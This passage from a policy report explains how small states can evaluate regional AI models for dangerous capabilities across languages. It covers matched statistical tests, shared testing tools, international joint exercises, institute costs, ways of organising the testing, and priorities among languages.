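Here b is the number of questions the model got right only in the local language (20), c is the number it got right only in English (8), and n is the number of questions (100). The difference is 12 percentage points and the standard error is √26.56 / 100, or about 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points.

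Matching the questions makes the test more precise. If the tester had used 100 questions in English and a different 100 in the local language, the difference between the same two scores would have a standard error of about 7 points. The confidence interval would run from about −2 to 26, so the tester couldn't be confident that there was any gap. An unmatched test would need about 180 questions in each language to be as precise as the matched one.

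The result is good evidence that the model does better in its local language on questions like these. A low English score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would therefore be a poor basis for ruling out the capability. The government should pay for testing in the local language if one of its triggers applies.

Adding 12 points to the model's English score on a virology test would be wrong, however, because the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points and may be quite different in virology. The result is also no evidence that the model is dangerous, because all the questions were harmless.

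The interval also doesn't allow for faulty questions. Suppose a reviewer finds that the translation gave away the answer to five of the 20 questions the model got right only in the local language. Without those five, 95 questions remain, of which the model got 15 right only in the local language and 8 right only in English. The gap falls to about 7 points, with an interval from −2 to 17, which is inconclusive. Because looking for faults only in the 20 can only make the gap smaller, the reviewer should check the 8 questions that favoured English just as carefully, along with some of the others, without knowing which are which.

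Equal scores can also be misleading. If the model got 14 questions right only in the local language and 14 right only in English, the difference would be zero, but the interval would still run from about −10 to 10. The model could be 10 points better in its local language without the test showing it. If its English score is only 5 points below a threshold, the developer can't rely on this result to show that the model is also below the threshold in the local language. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 430 questions.

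Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so running each question several times and averaging the results removes some noise at little cost. The international exercise on AI agents ran its fraud and privacy tests only once for each model and language. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of 2 percentage points was only about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues paid more attention to patterns of behaviour than to exact rates.

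### Software and tests to build on

A small state doesn't have to write its own testing software. Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tests on different models and records their messages and tool calls in a standard form. The institutes that ran the hacking tests in the exercise on AI agents used Inspect with a version of Cybench that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had adapted and published. They analysed the results with HiBayES, another UK tool, which estimates the effects of the model, the task and the settings together, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. A tester could add language to this analysis as another factor.

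Singapore used Moonshot, its own free tool, to run the fraud and privacy tests. It then sent the results to the other teams with grading guides that included calculators for the main statistics. This let the teams grade answers in their own languages without running the models.

The Japan AI Safety Institute released a free evaluation environment, including software and test questions, in September 2025. It covers ten subjects, such as toxic output, fairness and privacy. It can test a model's safeguards against giving out information about terrorism, but it isn't designed to measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. The institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) says that companies that tried it found too few ready-made test sets, no arrangements for keeping those sets up to date and out of training data, and no clear thresholds for judging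 a result. A small state could use the software to test a public chatbot, but would have to add the dangerous-capability evaluations itself.

India offers a good example of how to recruit people who know the language. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes Samiksha, a project by CIP, the data company Karya and Microsoft Research. The partners first interviewed civil society groups about what people ask chatbots in fields such as health and farming. Karya's workers then wrote questions based on local experience and compared models' answers, and experts checked a sample of their judgments. The project produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgments. Brazil and Uganda have shown interest, and Sri Lanka has already run a small version.

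Samiksha tests whether answers are useful, not whether they are dangerous. But the people who worked on it could also write the harmless half of a matched test, check what local web searches return, or choose the political issues for a persuasion experiment. They shouldn't work on sensitive questions about weapons, because a project with so many participants can't keep them secret.

### How the international network shares the work

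The joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are the best example of how countries can divide up this kind of testing. The network is a group of government institutes that began meeting in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025.

In the exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and privacy, and the UK led on hacking. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the hacking results without running the tests themselves. For fraud and privacy, each institute graded answers in one to three languages, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English answers.

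Kenya's team also wrote ten tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Some tasks mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and its mobile payment service M-Pesa. Singapore's Hindi team replaced these with Airtel and Airtel Money. The tasks became part of the test in all nine languages, though apparently only four of the 70 contributors listed by Seah and colleagues were from Kenya. A small team can evidently shape a shared test if it brings local knowledge the others lack.

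Joining an exercise doesn't guarantee that a country's own model gets tested, because the participants choose the models together. The French team got around this by running the whole fraud and privacy test on another model, which it hosted itself, with its own instructions for the LLM judge. Kenya could do the same with a Swahili model, using the existing Kiswahili translations.

Two countries can also work together without waiting for the whole network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, to follow up on a problem they had noticed in the larger exercise.

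### What institutes cost

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives approximate staff numbers for four institutions:

| Institution | Staff |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 200 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 60 |
| EU AI Office | 60 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 30, including part-time staff |

Japan's government plans to roughly double the staff of its institute. But the institute reports that AI specialists are scarce and that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring harder. It also works with many other bodies that have different rules for handling information, which slows it down. Both problems would probably be worse in a poorer country.

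Budgets vary even more. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the financial year in which the article was published. It puts the UK institute's annual budget at about A$120 million, 34 times Australia's budget for that year.

A state can run the first steps of the procedure for far less. Apart from translation, the matched test needs only a few people for some weeks. Computing also costs little, and even the hacking tests with a very large token budget would cost about $4,000. The main expense is recruiting hundreds of people, sometimes more than 1,000, for experiments on persuasion and uplift.

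### Four ways to organise the testing

A government can set up its own testing institute, pool resources with neighbouring states, pay a university to run the tests, or rely on a larger partner such as the UK's institute.

| | Cost | Independence | Access to restricted questions | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Highest, because it needs permanent staff and secure computers | Free to set its own priorities, but may answer to a ministry that paid for the model | Depends on agreements with the owners of the questions | Good if the state can afford it |
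| Regional pool | Shared, with extra spending on coordination | Members can check one another, but may also block an embarrassing result | One agreement might cover several members if export rules allow it | More countries and more places for a leak |
| University contract | Low for each project | Good if the researchers are free to publish | Usually poor, so researchers may have to write their own | Varies widely |
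| Larger partner | Low | Weakest, because the partner decides what to test and sees the results first | Best | Usually strong, because the questions stay with their owner |

A national testing institute may not be independent. Governments often pay for regional models and want them to succeed, so a testing team in the ministry that funds a model may feel pressure to approve it. Placing the team outside that ministry and publishing the capability thresholds before testing would help.

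Pooling makes most sense where several countries share a language or a model. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one good translation could serve all three. SEA-LION covers much of Southeast Asia, where a pool is already forming. In October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a declaration that set up an AI safety network (ASEAN, 2025). Its tasks include sharing knowledge and coordinating research, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, but the declaration left ministers to decide how to run and fund it. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that Malaysia will host the secretariat. Until the network has money and technical staff, its members can't count on it to test models.

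Universities can do more than run harmless tests. Jin and colleagues, all at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, built a framework in which each subject has four parts: knowledge questions, scenarios for long conversations, open-ended requests and a scoring guide. They tested each question in the language of its source, Chinese or English, and they restrict access to the sensitive material. Another university could write the four parts in Khmer and use the same software.

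Their experience also shows why a contract should pay for human graders. Three experts graded 50 conversations and 50 answers that an LLM judge had also graded. On a 100-point scale, the judge scored the models' resistance to harmful requests about 24 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher. It ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts (correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmfulness). The judge could therefore help compare two models, but a 50-point threshold set by experts would represent a quite different level of resistance or harmfulness if applied to the judge's scores.

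A country can also take part in international work by contracting outside organisations. Australia drew on three research bodies (CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute and the UNSW AI Institute) and two companies (Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs) for the exercise on AI agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

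A larger partner is most useful for restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If the regional model's weights are public, the partner can download the model, run the questions on its own computers and send back the scores without sharing the questions. This works immediately in English, but a Khmer version would need a vetted Khmer speaker to work at the partner's site.

The government should ask the partner for separate scores by language and the number of refusals, not just a verdict of safe or unsafe. It should also run the matched test itself to learn whether the partner tested the model in the language it handles best. Some partners also offer training. The Japan AI Safety Institute has helped run courses with Japan's development agency and a regional cybersecurity centre, and it plans to give emerging countries more technical help.

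Most small states would probably do best to combine these options. A handful of officials could set the thresholds, keep a list of trusted native-speaking graders and make the final decision. They could pay a university to build the matched test, share translations with neighbours and ask a larger partner to run the restricted questions. This would cost far less than a full institute, and the state would still know enough to question the partner's results.

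### Which languages come first?

Nobody can test a model thoroughly in every language. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers sort languages into three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, a second group would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and some targeted research. Tests of whether people can get around a model's safeguards should cover more languages, because attackers can use languages that few people normally use with the model.

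With these tiers, speakers of small languages get the least testing, and the tiers could also reinforce themselves. If nobody tests a model properly in Lao, nobody will find evidence that Lao deserves more attention. The Forum lists low-resource status and regional threats among the factors to consider when choosing languages, so a small language could in principle move up. But the number of speakers is also a factor, and a developer under pressure to save money can easily use it to justify leaving Lao in the lowest tier.

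The tiers are reasonable for a leading developer whose model handles hundreds of languages and is strongest in English, but they make little sense for a model built for Khmer, which needs thorough testing in Khmer no matter how few people speak it. Governments also shouldn't assume that a leading developer has tested its own model well in their language, even if it has published many English results.

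A regional model that covers many languages raises the same problem on a smaller scale. SEA-LION's developers, for example, could test Indonesian carefully and Lao hardly at all. A fairer approach is to run the matched test in every language the model is meant to serve, then spend the money for expert tests on the languages with the most worrying results. Translating the matched test into ten languages would cost about $18,000, at $1,800 each.
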